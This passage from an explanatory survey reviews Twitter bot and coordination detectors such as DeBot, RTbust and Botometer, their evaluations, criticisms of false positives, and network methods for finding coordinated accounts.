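DeBot had collected more than 730,000 accounts by March 2017, according to the University of New Mexico's *What is DeBot?*. Chavoshi and colleagues had no reliable list of bots to check against, so they compared DeBot's results with other evidence. Within 12 weeks, Twitter had suspended about 45% of a sample, and Botometer flagged 59% of the same sample. Crowd workers also compared fifty pairs of accounts, and their answers indicated that 94% of the synchronised tweets shared the same information. This match is good evidence of coordination,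 but two fans who retweet the same star would also pass the crowd workers' check.

The activity data show why comparing accounts can help. The bots DeBot detected posted an average of 13.8 tweets in two hours and deleted 9.4, a net gain of 4.4. Ordinary accounts posted 5.1 and deleted 0.7, which also leaves 4.4. A detector that measured only how fast an account's tweet count grew would have found no difference between the two groups.

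### RTbust: learning patterns of retweeting

RTbust looks for accounts with similar retweeting habits, whether or not they act at the same moment. For *RTBUST*, Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019) collected all 9,989,819 retweets in Italian from 17 to 30 June 2018, made by 1,446,250 users. They kept only accounts that averaged between 2 and 50 retweets a day. Most users retweeted far less, so this left 63,762 accounts, or about 4%.

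The team first plotted the time of each retweet against the time of the original tweet. People usually retweeted recent posts after short, irregular delays. Sometimes they scrolled down a feed and retweeted several posts in a row, each older than the last. Some suspicious accounts retweeted almost everything within seconds, and others worked in sessions of nearly equal length or went systematically through very old tweets.

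RTbust is meant to find such patterns without a description of them in advance. It starts by giving each account a series with one number for every second of the two weeks. The number is zero if the account did nothing in that second. Otherwise, it is the time of the original tweet, in seconds from the start of the two weeks. To save space, RTbust replaces each run of zeros with its length, written as a negative number. If an account does nothing for five seconds, retweets a post from second 3 and then does nothing for ten minutes, its series is −5, 3, −600.

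A neural network called a variational autoencoder then compresses each series. One half of the network, the encoder, reduces the series to eight numbers, and the other half tries to rebuild the series from them. The network is trained to rebuild the series accurately, so the encoder has to keep the most informative patterns. RTbust passes each account's eight numbers to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves out isolated points. It then labels the clustered accounts as bots and the rest as people, because Mazza and colleagues expected people to be too varied to form clusters.

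To test RTbust, the researchers labelled about 1,000 accounts, 51% of them bots. They compared it with Botometer, with the supervised variant of digital DNA, and with HoloScope, which looks for unusually dense groups of accounts that retweet the same posts. They also tried replacing RTbust's neural network with simpler ways of extracting features.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
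| Retweet rate alone | 0.353 | 0.359 | 0.356 | −0.312 |
| Botometer | 0.695 | 0.310 | 0.429 | 0.205 |
| HoloScope | 0.286 | 0.005 | 0.010 | −0.041 |
| Digital DNA, supervised | 0.656 | 0.898 | 0.758 | 0.454 |
| RTbust with 12 hand-chosen features | 0.528 | 0.771 | 0.627 | 0.077 |
| RTbust with principal component analysis | 0.511 | 0.951 | 0.665 | 0.045 |
| RTbust with time-based components | 0.523 | 0.951 | 0.675 | 0.117 |
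| RTbust with the neural network | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.869 | 0.757 |

RTbust's scores mean that it caught 334 of 410 bots and wrongly flagged 25 of 401 people. The neural network was essential, because the three simpler versions without it did about as well as flagging every account.

RTbust's margin over the other methods may be inflated. It learns without labels, but Mazza and colleagues used the labelled accounts to choose how many numbers to keep and the minimum cluster size, then reported the score on the same accounts. They had also labelled the accounts following the guidelines from the 2017 test, which recommend comparing accounts with one another.

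Digital DNA did much worse here than on the Rome bots. It still found 90% of the bots but, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged nearly half the people. Some of these errors probably occurred because all the people in this test retweeted often, so many of their strings must have contained long runs of Ts. Cresci and Maurizio Tesconi helped develop both methods, so careless use of a rival's detector is unlikely to explain the poor result.

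### People who act alike

Fans are the most obvious exception to the premise that people behave differently from one another. DeBot usually found about 1,500 bots a day, but over two days in April 2016 it flagged about 12,000 accounts. Most of them supported one of three pop groups, and that week a music award show was holding an online vote for "Best Fan Army". Chavoshi and colleagues suggest that someone hired bots to promote the groups or manipulate the vote. They don't consider that many of the accounts may have been real fans posting the same hashtags as fast as they could. Posting 40 times an hour in near-perfect synchrony would be difficult by hand, but some fans may have used software to help.

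RTbust produced a similar case, a cluster of almost 300 unlabelled accounts that retweeted almost nothing but the Italian singer Valerio Scanu and an account called ArmataScanu ("Scanu army"). Mazza and colleagues call this a botnet because its retweets follow regular patterns, including long runs back through old posts, but a devoted fan working through a singer's timeline would leave a similar trace. The evidence is better for a second cluster of 44 accounts, which promoted two car makers and a motoring site, because none had a real profile picture and they posted only retweets and images.

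Political activists can be synchronised too. In *A Combined Synchronization Index for Grassroots Activism on Social Media*, Ng and Carley (2022) studied Twitter activity around six events, including the 2021 Capitol riot and protests against Covid lockdowns. They counted two users as synchronised when they posted the same hashtag, link or mention within five minutes, and gave higher scores to pairs that did so often or in more than one way. In most of the events, people had higher scores than bots.

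This result shows that synchrony alone is poor evidence of automation, but it doesn't refute DeBot, which requires far closer agreement. The US primaries collection averaged about 600 original tweets every five minutes, all gathered through one hashtag, so many of the matches could be coincidences. Ng and Carley also left out retweets, which botnets like the one in Rome relied on, and took their bot labels from a classifier that evaluates accounts one at a time.

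News feeds cause a different problem because they are often automated but don't pretend to be people. DeBot's clusters included a set of celebrity news accounts and another of Australian horse-racing accounts. Mazza and colleagues found that the most active retweeters in their data were openly automated and seemed harmless, and the limit of 50 retweets a day removed them. This filter is sensible, but it relies on harmless bots being unusually active.

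### Bots that behave at random

Randomness helps a bot evade detection only if it affects what the detector measures. In *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter*, Echeverria and Zhou (2017) found more than 350,000 bots that posted random quotations from Star Wars novels. The text varied, but the bots were otherwise alike. If they posted only quotations, digital DNA would encode each one as a string of As.

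Random actions are a more serious threat. Cresci and colleagues conceded in 2017 that bots with a more varied mix of actions might escape detection, and in 2019 they found that simulated bots did. They had proposed switching to the longest common subsequence, which allows gaps. For example, ACT is a subsequence of AACAT but not a substring. They hoped this would also catch people paid to post spam, who behave less uniformly than bots.

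The change would make unrelated people look similar too, because two random strings drawn from a three-letter alphabet typically share a subsequence about 70% as long as the strings themselves. The method would also lose its linear running time, because there is no known fast way to find the longest subsequence common to many strings.

Timing is easier to disguise, since an operator can add a random delay to each post. Chavoshi and colleagues admit that DeBot is "easily avoidable" in this way, but say it still found new bots every day for over a year. They infer that Twitter was not acting against these bots, but Twitter suspended 45% of their sample, so at least some operators had a reason to change. The steady supply of synchronised bots suggests that many didn't, although DeBot would no longer have detected the bots of any who did.

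## Botometer: a single-account classifier that stayed in use

Digital DNA, DeBot and RTbust judge an account by comparing it with others, so they are little help for checking a single account. A team at Indiana University built a tool for that purpose, released it in May 2014 as BotOrNot and later renamed it Botometer. It missed about four in five of the Rome bots in the 2017 test, yet it became the most widely used bot detector in social science. Its developers kept changing the training data, the features and eventually the design, but never switched to comparing accounts with one another.

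### From username to score

A user typed a Twitter username into a website, and the program fetched the account's recent tweets and the tweets that mentioned it. As Davis, Varol and colleagues explain in *BotOrNot* (2016), the program then computed more than 1,000 features, such as the median follower count of the account's contacts, the gaps between its tweets and its use of different parts of speech. Seven random forests evaluated these features. One used all of them to produce the overall score, and the other six each used one class of feature, so a user could see whether, for example, the account's timing or wording looked most like a bot's.

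The first version learned from about 16,000 human accounts and 15,000 accounts labeled as bots, which Caverlee's team had caught with decoys. Its AUC in cross-validation was 0.95, but Davis and colleagues warned that this probably overstated its performance because the examples were old. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, by Gallwitz and Kreil, raises the more basic objection that Caverlee's team had called the caught accounts "content polluters" and had not claimed that software ran them.

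| Version | Released | Features | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BotOrNot) | May 2014 | 1,150 | |
| 2 | May 2016 | 1,150 | Added 2,573 hand-labelled accounts |
| 3 | May 2018 | 1,209 | Added five collections of accounts, new features and a probability |
| 4 | 2020 | Over 1,200 | Added a classifier for each kind of bot |
| X | June 2024 | Profile data only | Supplies archived scores |

Some of the new features in version 3 targeted political operations. One looked for accounts that claimed to be on US Eastern time while most of their followers were on Moscow time. Another looked for signs of mass deletion, such as an account that had averaged one tweet a day over five years but had posted 500 a day for the past two days.

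### What the score means

The raw score is the share of a forest's decision trees that classify the account as a bot. If 30 trees out of 100 do, the score is 0.3. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) reports that many users took this to mean a 30% chance that the account was a bot, or that software did 30% of the posting. Both readings are wrong, because a higher score means only that the account looks more like the bots in the training data. (Kai-Cheng Yang, a Botometer developer, is not the Yang who tested the 2010 spam detectors.)

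In version 3 the developers changed the website's scale to 0 to 5, so that the score would look less like a probability. They also added a figure that really is meant as one, the Complete Automation Probability, which comes from Bayes' rule:

P(bot | S) = p × P(S | bot) / [p × P(S | bot) + (1 − p) × P(S | human)]

S is the score and p is the share of bots in the population. P(S | bot) and P(S | human) are the rates at which labelled bots and labelled people get that score. Suppose a score is four times as common among bots as among people. If half of all accounts are bots, an account with that score has an 80% chance of being a bot. The chance falls to 41% if 15% of accounts are bots, and to 17% if 5% are.

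Botometer sets p at 15%, the top of the 9% to 15% range that members of the same team had estimated for Twitter in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017). Gallwitz and Kreil point out that the estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer and that nobody had checked the results by hand. The probability therefore depends partly on the tool's own past output.

### Why social scientists adopted it

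The developers wanted to spare researchers and reporters the work of building their own classifiers. In December 2015 they opened an interface that let programs check accounts in bulk, and it served over 540,000 requests in about a month. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial for social scientists, reports that the total had passed half a billion by 2022.

A researcher studying an election or a vaccine debate might have a million accounts to classify and no training in machine learning. Botometer scored any public account with at least one tweet, whether or not it belonged to a botnet. Publications in leading journals then made it seem a safe choice. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) found 918 Google Scholar results that mentioned Botometer. One was a study in which the Pew Research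 Center estimated that automated accounts posted two-thirds of the tweets linking to popular websites.

In *Botometer 101*, the developers also say they did not adopt unsupervised methods because such methods find only "specific, predefined behaviors" and so don't suit a general tool. This objection has some merit, since DeBot detects only synchronised posting. But the developers also accepted that supervised classifiers like theirs miss coordinated bots that look normal when examined individually.

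### Leaving one botnet out

Ordinary cross-validation hides how badly a supervised detector does on unfamiliar bots. It puts some bots from each botnet in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector is tested only on botnets it was trained on. Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues proposed a stricter test, "leave one botnet out", in *LOBO* (2018). They removed one class of bot from the training data, trained a classifier on the rest and measured how many of the removed bots it detected.

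Their collection held more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 classes, including the Star Wars bots, the accounts DeBot had found and the bots from the 2017 study. To collect human accounts, they started from a real user and gathered the accounts that user followed, then the accounts those followed, and so on, assuming that people rarely follow bots. The classifier used 30 common features. For the main test, the researchers drew 500 bots from each class that had enough, added an equal number of human accounts and repeated this 100 times per class.

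The classifier was about 94% accurate when it had trained on every class. When one class was missing, it caught an average of only 58% of the bots in that class, and the results varied enormously:

| Class left out of training | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Bursty bots, which posted malicious links and then fell silent | 98% |
| Star Wars bots | 62% |
| Rome retweeters | 49% |
| Spammers from the 2011–13 study of evasion | 2% |
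| Accounts that tweeted job offers | 2% |
| Talnts promoters | 0.7% |

(The paper's text describes the 0.7% group as the Italian retweeters, but that group has 3,320 accounts, far more than the Rome botnet ever had, so the two descriptions seem to have been swapped.)

The classifier missed the evasion-study spammers and the job-offer accounts because they differed from its other examples. Both groups were traditional spambots, so the results don't simply show new bots becoming too advanced for old detectors.

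Even the 58% is probably too high. Purchased fake followers appear in the collection once as a class of 721 accounts and again as three classes of 33, 64 and 624, which add up to 721. When the researchers left out one version, the same accounts almost certainly stayed in the training data under another label. Without the two affected classes, the average falls to 52%.

Training on a few examples of a bot type often made the classifier much better at detecting it. With eight Talnts promoters in the training data, the classifier caught 72% of the others, and with 32 it caught 95%. The spammers from the evasion study were harder to detect, and 32 examples raised the share caught to only 49%.

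Echeverría and colleagues also ran Botometer on samples from each class. Botometer scored 92% of the Rome bots above 0.5 but fewer than 3% of the Bursty bots. It most likely improved on the Rome bots because version 3 had been trained on the 2017 collection. If so, adding new training data is effective, but only after someone has found and labelled the new bots.

### A specialist for each kind of bot

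Adding a few hundred new bots to the training data of a single large classifier has little effect when the data already contains tens of thousands of old ones. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, designed version 4 to deal with this. When they trained classifiers on one collection of accounts and tested them on another, people generally got low bot scores, but so did unfamiliar bots. Human accounts were similar across collections, while each kind of bot had its own distinguishing features. Fake followers stood out because they followed many more accounts than followed them, and traditional spambots because of their use of adjectives.

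Version 4 keeps a general classifier that has trained on all the data and adds a specialist for each class of bot. In the published experiments the classes were simple bots, spammers, fake followers, self-declared bots, political bots and a remainder. Each specialist learns from one class and an equal number of people drawn from all the collections. Every classifier then scores the account, and the most confident one decides:

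winner = the classifier with the highest s′, where s′₀ = 1 − s₀ and s′ᵢ = sᵢ for each specialist i

Here s₀ is the general classifier's bot score, so 1 − s₀ is its vote for "human". Suppose s₀ is 0.3, the fake-follower specialist gives 0.9 and the other specialists give less than 0.5. The vote for "human" is 0.7, which is lower than 0.9, so the account counts as a bot. The general classifier alone would have labeled it human. If s₀ had been 0.05, the vote for "human" would have been 0.95 and the account would have counted as human.

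Under this rule one specialist can overrule all the other classifiers. That should catch more bots, but it also gives every real person several chances to be mistaken for one. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues compared versions 3 and 4 on collections that they had held out of training:

| Test | Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six collections | 3 | 52% | 42% | 47% |
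| | 4 | 64% | 84% | 73% |
| Collections combined, without duplicates | 3 | 70% | 77% | 73% |
| | 4 | 70% | 86% | 77% |

Recall rose on both measures and precision did not fall, so the extra false alarms did not appear in these tests. The size of the improvement is less certain. The average gives a collection with 27 bots as much weight as one with 7,102. Two of the six collections also shared bots with version 4's training data, although version 4 still beat version 3 on them after the developers removed the overlap. About three-quarters of the bots in the combined set come from a single collection of accounts that tweeted about stocks. Flagging every account in the combined set would give an F1 of 68%, so a rise from 73% to 77% is modest.

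The design lets the developers train a new specialist classifier without changing the others. When they trained both versions on examples from an unfamiliar collection, 50 at a time, version 4 improved faster.

Version 4 also gave high scores to 332 accounts that the training data listed as human and version 3 had scored low. The researchers read 50 of them and found that most had outdated labels because the accounts had gone silent for years, turned to spam or come under the control of outside applications. Three-quarters of the 332 came from the original decoy-era collection, so the developers dropped that collection from the public release's training data. The release had an AUC of 0.99 in cross-validation, but it had been trained on most of the collections previously used as unseen tests, so the figure doesn't measure how well it handles new kinds of bot.

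### When most of the flagged accounts are people

Critics were at least as concerned about Botometer mistaking people for bots. Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 accounts, of which 500 are bots, and uses a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people. It flags 450 bots and 475 people. More than half of the flagged accounts belong to people, and a researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report 9.25% bots instead of 5%. On a balanced test with 500 bots and 500 people, the same detector would flag 450 bots and 25 people, so about 95% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

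If the error rates are known, arithmetic can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

But error rates differ across populations. If the detector wrongly flagged 9.25% of people, a collection with no bots would produce the same 925 flagged accounts.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tried to measure version 3's errors. From March to June 2019, they collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts. They chose cases that should have been easy, including members of the US Congress and the German parliament, openly declared bots, and accounts that Botometer's own team had labelled. The AUC was 0.93 for separating US politicians from declared bots but only 0.77 for German politicians.

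They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots and applied a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German party followers had used. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When the human accounts were German politicians, the share of flagged accounts that were bots fell to 24%. Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the declared bots and 7% of the German politicians had at least one score on each side of the threshold, so their labels could depend on the day a study collected its scores.

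In the paper on version 4, the developers agreed that version 3 produced too many false positives and false negatives, and said this was one reason for the new design. But they thought the critics had overestimated false positives by assuming that no politician's account was automated, when media teams often run such accounts with scheduling software. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser went back to the 27 politicians' accounts that had scored above 0.76 and found signs of automation in only one account, which copied Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others were inactive. This answers the developers' objection, at least at that threshold. Their other complaint, that the test left out suspended accounts, still applies.

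The two sides gave similar practical advice. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommended checking flagged accounts by hand, and *Botometer 101* recommends labelling a sample of the accounts being studied before choosing a threshold. The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. In the tutorial's example, likely bots posted a larger share of the tweets about two cryptocurrencies than of the tweets about Apple's stock at a threshold of 0.5, but a smaller share at 0.7.

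The tutorial itself makes a mistake about base rates, however. It describes a cut-off as having "a false positive rate of 10%" when 10% of the accounts above it are human. The false positive rate is actually the share of human accounts that get flagged, which can be very different from the share of flagged accounts that are human. In the example of the 10,000 accounts, the first is 5% and the second is 51%.

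### Reading the flagged accounts

Gallwitz and Kreil doubted that the accounts flagged in published studies included any social bots. Researchers rarely shared their lists, so the two first repeated the German study, which had reported that 9.9% of the parties' followers were bots in 2017. In May 2019 they used Botometer to score 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once, and it flagged 51.8% of them at the original threshold.

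They examined every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in all, looking at its tweets, their timing and the applications it used. They concluded that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, including one whose owner was asking Microsoft for help with her account. Others had been inactive for months or years, or had let a mobile game post the player's progress.

For a second test, Gallwitz and Kreil used a list of 197,971 supposed bots, shared by researchers who had studied vaccine tweets. They selected every 1,500th account and could examine 121. They judged that 116 of these were run by people without any automation. Those people included paediatricians, a trauma surgeon and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were in the study because they had retweeted an appeal for a canine blood donor that mentioned vaccinations. The other five accounts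 used some automation, for purposes such as listing Dutch research jobs, and none of them was spreading criticism of vaccines.

Two other teams had similar results. One checked 500 accounts from a debate about masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. The other checked 68 accounts with high scores and found one that was automated.

*Botometer 101* answers critics of this kind without naming them. It says some select small sets of accounts with high error rates to argue that no detector works or that social bots don't exist, and calls such arguments disingenuous. The charge of cherry-picking partly applies to another of Gallwitz and Kreil's tests, in which they ran Botometer on lists of well-known people. Botometer flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018 but only 0.4% a year later, perhaps because the developers had added them to the training data.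 The charge doesn't apply to the two systematic samples, which drew from every part of the flagged lists.

Those samples are strong evidence that the two studies mostly counted people, but weaker evidence that there were no bots. Finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with a true share of up to about 2.7%, or some 7,000 of the 270,572 flagged followers. Eleven of the selected vaccine accounts had disappeared before anyone could read them, and bots may have been more common among those. Crowd workers who also read accounts one at a time missed most of the Rome bots, though Gallwitz and Kreil looked much more closely. Both samples used scores from before version 4. In May 2022, version 4 still gave inactive accounts high scores, but the website had begun to display a warning.

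Gallwitz and Kreil also call the usual way of estimating the share of bots circular, because a researcher who expects many bots will choose a low threshold and find many. This criticism is fair for studies that only count accounts above a threshold. Hand-checking a random sample of both flagged and unflagged accounts avoids the problem, because it gives the error rates that the correction above requires.

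In 2022, Elon Musk disputed Twitter's report that fewer than 5% of its accounts were fake or spam, a figure Botometer's developers noted in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022). Musk's team used Botometer to estimate that the figure was 33% of "visible accounts". Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour* quotes Kai-Cheng Yang's response that this number "doesn't mean anything", because Musk had not said which threshold he used.

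### After free access to Twitter data ended

Musk bought Twitter later that year, and in early 2023 the company ended the free data access that Botometer and most other academic detectors relied on. Researchers had been able to collect millions of tweets a day for free. Under the new prices, $100 a month bought 10,000 tweets, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and larger packages cost up to $42,000 a month, according to an opinion piece in The Hill. Botometer normally read an account's 200 latest tweets and tweets that mentioned it, so 10,000 tweets would cover at most 50 accounts. With free access, a researcher had been able to check up to 43,200 accounts a day.

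That year, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers and learned of more than 100 projects that were cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms because of the changes. About half of the respondents worried about being sued for studying the platform. One of the researchers behind the survey told Columbia Journalism Review that Botometer was "effectively defunct".

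The loss also affected old data. Twitter's rules had let academics share the ID numbers of accounts and tweets, which other teams then used to download the content again. *The End of the Rehydration Era*, by Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues, describes how the changes undermined this practice in bot research. A published list of labelled bots is of little use for training a new classifier if nobody can afford to download what the bots posted.

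Botometer returned in June 2024 as an archive called Botometer X. According to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*, a guide from Indiana's Observatory on Social Media, the archive supplies scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. The scores come from BotometerLite, a faster model that uses only profile information, rather than from version 4 and its specialised classifiers. Each score has a date, which matters because the account may have changed hands or behaviour since. Accounts created after the data was collected have no archived score, but users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*.

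Data from X remain hard to get in 2026. *From (almost) open to heavily restricted data access* (Golland, Watteler and colleagues, 2026) examines the platform's rules. Botometer scores still appear in new work, such as the 2026 study of cancer misinformation, and researchers continue to publish supervised detectors. Some bot research has moved to other platforms. Reddit was the most popular alternative in the 2023 survey, and *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) studies bots there.

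## Coordination networks: finding accounts that act together, automated or not

Botometer estimates how closely one account resembles known bots. From about 2018, many researchers and the largest platforms instead asked whether a set of accounts was working together, whether run by software or people. Facebook had already compared accounts internally with CopyCatch and SynchroTrap, mainly to catch fake likes and spam. The newer work targeted political campaigns, some of which used no automation.

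### Campaigns run by people

The Internet Research Agency was the best-known example. Ferran's *Twitter releases 'motherlode' of data on alleged Russian, Iranian influence operations* (2018) calls it a "troll farm" that worked day and night. Its employees wrote the posts themselves, so even a perfect bot detector would not have flagged their accounts. AFP's *Twitter releases 10 million tweets from foreign influence efforts* (2018) quotes analysts who thought Americans were most vulnerable to accounts with "carefully crafted personalities" that posted original material and worked their way into activist communities.

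Twitter's *Retrospective Review* (2019) counts 50,258 automated accounts linked to Russia that tweeted about the 2016 US election and produced about 1% of all tweets on the subject. Bot detection could have exposed those accounts, but not the ones that employees ran by hand.

Grimme and two co-authors argued in 2018 that detecting automation was not enough, and they tested Botometer on their own bots. Thirty accounts followed and retweeted German Twitter users for four weeks, then began to promote #songmoji, an invented hashtag for a game in which players write song titles in emoji. Almost all the average Botometer scores fell when the promotion began, so the bots looked more human to Botometer just as they started to campaign together. In a smaller experiment, three bots that retweeted posts about bitcoin at fixed times, 50 times a day, scored only about 0.5.

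The researchers concluded that the field should look for orchestrated activity by any mixture of bots, cyborgs and people. Their experiments support only part of that conclusion, since every account was a bot, at least at first, and Botometer may have struggled because it was trained mostly on English. A better bot detector could in principle have caught them all, though no such tool could expose a campaign that people run by hand.

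### The platforms' rule against coordinated deception

On 31 July 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that it had removed 32 Pages and accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Three weeks later it removed 652 Pages, groups and accounts that originated in Iran. Facebook's *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran* (2018), about a further removal that October, defines the offence as running a network of accounts to deceive people about who is behind it or what it is doing. The definition doesn't mention automation or depend on whether the posts are true. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia*, stresses that the company acted on behaviour, not content.

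Facebook has changed its policy on whether coordinated accounts must be fake to break its rules. In September 2018, Sandberg (2018), then the company's chief operating officer, told the US Senate that its ban on coordination covered "both fake and authentic accounts" that worked together to mislead people. The current policy, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, is narrower because it requires false identities to be central to the operation.

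Twitter also suspended 284 accounts on 21 August 2018 and another 486 within a week for what it called "coordinated manipulation", according to *Twitter Suspends Nearly 500 More Accounts for ‘Coordinated Manipulation’* (Morris, 2018). New rules in October let it remove any account that it could reliably attribute to an organisation already known for breaking the rules. That month it also published more than 10 million tweets from accounts that it attributed to Russian and Iranian operations, which gave outside researchers labelled examples to study.

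Facebook and Twitter both relied heavily on private data. *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2018) explains that Facebook connected one network to Iranian state media through website registrations, related IP addresses and Pages with the same administrators. Twitter first identified its Iranian accounts by shared phone numbers and email addresses. Outsiders could see none of this evidence except the website registrations.

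### From shared traces to clusters

Outsiders can see what accounts post, though, and Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned this into a general method. Several of them had also worked on Botometer. The method needs no labelled accounts and works as follows:

1. Choose a behavioural trace, meaning something that independent users would seldom have in common, such as a set of links, images or retweets.
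2. Link every account to its traces. This gives a bipartite network, with accounts on one side, traces on the other and no links within a side.
3. Project this onto a network of accounts alone, by linking two accounts directly if they have traces in common.
4. Weight each link by how similar the two accounts are, and discard the weak links.
5. Read off the clusters. As in SynchroTrap, each connected set of accounts counts as one.

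Popular traces need special treatment, because two strangers may easily share the same front-page story. One remedy is to weight each trace by its rarity, for example by log₂(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that share the trace. The similarity of two accounts can then be the cosine of their lists of weights:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two accounts' weights for trace i, or zero if an account didn't share it.

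Suppose four accounts, A, B, C and D, all share a link to one news story. A also shares links P and Q, B shares P, Q and R, C shares R, and D shares S. The news story's link has a weight of log₂(4/4) = 0, while P, Q and R each have a weight of log₂(4/2) = 1, and S has a weight of log₂(4/1) = 2.

| Pair | Links in common | Jaccard similarity | Similarity with rarity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | News, P, Q | 0.75 | 0.82 |
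| B and C | News, R | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| C and D | News | 0.33 | 0 |
| A and C | News | 0.25 | 0 |
| A and D | News | 0.25 | 0 |
| B and D | News | 0.20 | 0 |

Jaccard similarity, which ignores rarity, connects all the accounts. The rarity weights remove the four links based only on the news story, but the result still depends on the cut-off. At 0.7 the only cluster is A and B, but at 0.5 C joins them, although A and C share only the news story.

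### Hong Kong images and a gun-control app

One of the five case studies examined images in tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Twitter gives every uploaded image a new address, so Pacheco and colleagues compared the images' colours instead. They counted the pixels in 128 bands each of red, green and blue, giving 384 numbers per image, and treated images with identical numbers as the same trace. They excluded retweets and accounts with fewer than five image tweets. They then measured the Jaccard similarity between accounts and kept the strongest 1% of links.

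Of the 2,945 accounts in the data, 315 fell into three suspicious clusters. One cluster supported the protests, with English text in its images, and the other two opposed them in Chinese. The method evidently found groups that circulated the same material. But protesters also share the same posters, and Pacheco and colleagues say the result doesn't show whether a group was malicious or automated.

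Another case study used hashtags from the weeks around the 2018 US midterm elections. Pacheco and colleagues expected that operators might use a language model to reword their messages, but would still need the same hashtags to reach the same audience. They linked two accounts if both had posted an identical sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. They found 1,809 such accounts in data on 59.4 million, in 617 daily instances.

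The largest group on 22 October had 404 accounts, all tweeting through an app called Backfire Trump. The app sent President Trump a message calling for stricter gun laws whenever someone died from gun violence. The tweets were clearly automated and coordinated, but the app posted on its users' behalf, so the accounts may well have belonged to real people who had signed up to protest. One of the smallest groups had two accounts that advertised an online casino.

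Coordinated accounts tended to have higher bot scores than other accounts, but in two of the three case studies where the team could check, most coordinated accounts scored as human. Some of these may still have been bots, because the scores came from versions of Botometer, which can miss bots that look normal when examined individually.

### Degrees of coordination

In the four-account example, C is in the cluster at one cut-off and outside it at another. In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) objected to choosing a single cut-off. They wanted to measure how coordinated each community was, without dividing accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated.

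The study collected 11.3 million tweets from about 1.2 million users in the month before the election, then kept the 1% who retweeted most (10,782 accounts). It measured the similarity between accounts by the tweets they had both retweeted, giving more weight to obscure ones. A statistical filter removed uninformative links between accounts but kept both strong and weak ones, leaving 276,775 links.

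The program then searched for communities, groups of accounts with many links to each other and few to the rest of the network. It raised the cut-off for link strength a little, removed the links below it and any accounts left without links, and searched again, starting from the communities it had just found. It repeated this until no links remained. The degree of coordination at each stage is the share of links that fall below the cut-off, so at 0.9 only the strongest tenth of links remain.

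This produced seven communities. The Conservative and Labour ones were large, with a small, strongly coordinated core and many loosely connected supporters. Small groups of activists were the most coordinated. Nearly all members of a campaign against the loan charge, a tax, were still connected at 0.9. The characteristic value was about 0.8 for a campaign for women affected by a rise in the pension age, and about 0.55 for a group that attacked Labour over antisemitism.

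Raising the cut-off also showed that the most coordinated accounts in the pensions campaign were tightly linked, which suggests organisation. Those in the Scottish National Party's community were scattered, so Nizzoli and colleagues doubt that they were working together.

For comparison, Nizzoli and colleagues applied a fixed similarity threshold of 0.9, taken from an early version of Pacheco and colleagues' work, and only six links remained. This choice makes fixed thresholds look worse than they need to. Pacheco and colleagues' own retweet study kept the strongest 0.5% of links, which would have left well over 1,000 here. Nizzoli and colleagues' broader point still holds, because any single threshold favours some communities over others. When they lowered the threshold, the Conservative group grew much faster than Labour's.

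Nizzoli and colleagues define coordination as a "latent, suspicious, or remarkable similarity" between users, so their method measures similarity and can include two strangers who admire the same politician and retweet the same speeches. They also found almost no relationship between coordination and Botometer scores, and concluded that coordination and automation are separate. The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence for it depends on how accurate Botometer's scores are.

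### Testing the method on known operations

A filter that keeps the strongest 1% of links between accounts will always keep some, even if every account acts independently. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) therefore compares accounts' actions with what chance would produce. It covers 26 operations with labelled accounts and seven kinds of action, such as using a hashtag, sharing a URL or replying to a post.

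For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, they measured the average gap between one account's action and the other's next one. They then randomised the times 100 times and counted how often the random gaps were at least as short. The p-value is

p = (r + 1) / 101

where r is that count. If 4 of the 100 random versions match or beat the real gap, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. After combining the p-values for all the items a pair shared, they turned the result into a score, −ln p − 1. The score averages zero for independent accounts and is about 2 when p is 0.05.

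Whether accounts look coordinated depends on how chance is modeled. One of the team's four models keeps each account's usual hours, so two people don't look coordinated just because they both tweet late at night. Another draws the random times from everyone who acted on the same item, which accounts for the burst of activity around a viral post.

Small groups are much harder to detect. In theory, with a large number of accounts, a search through every possible group can detect a coordinated one if its pairs have an average score above

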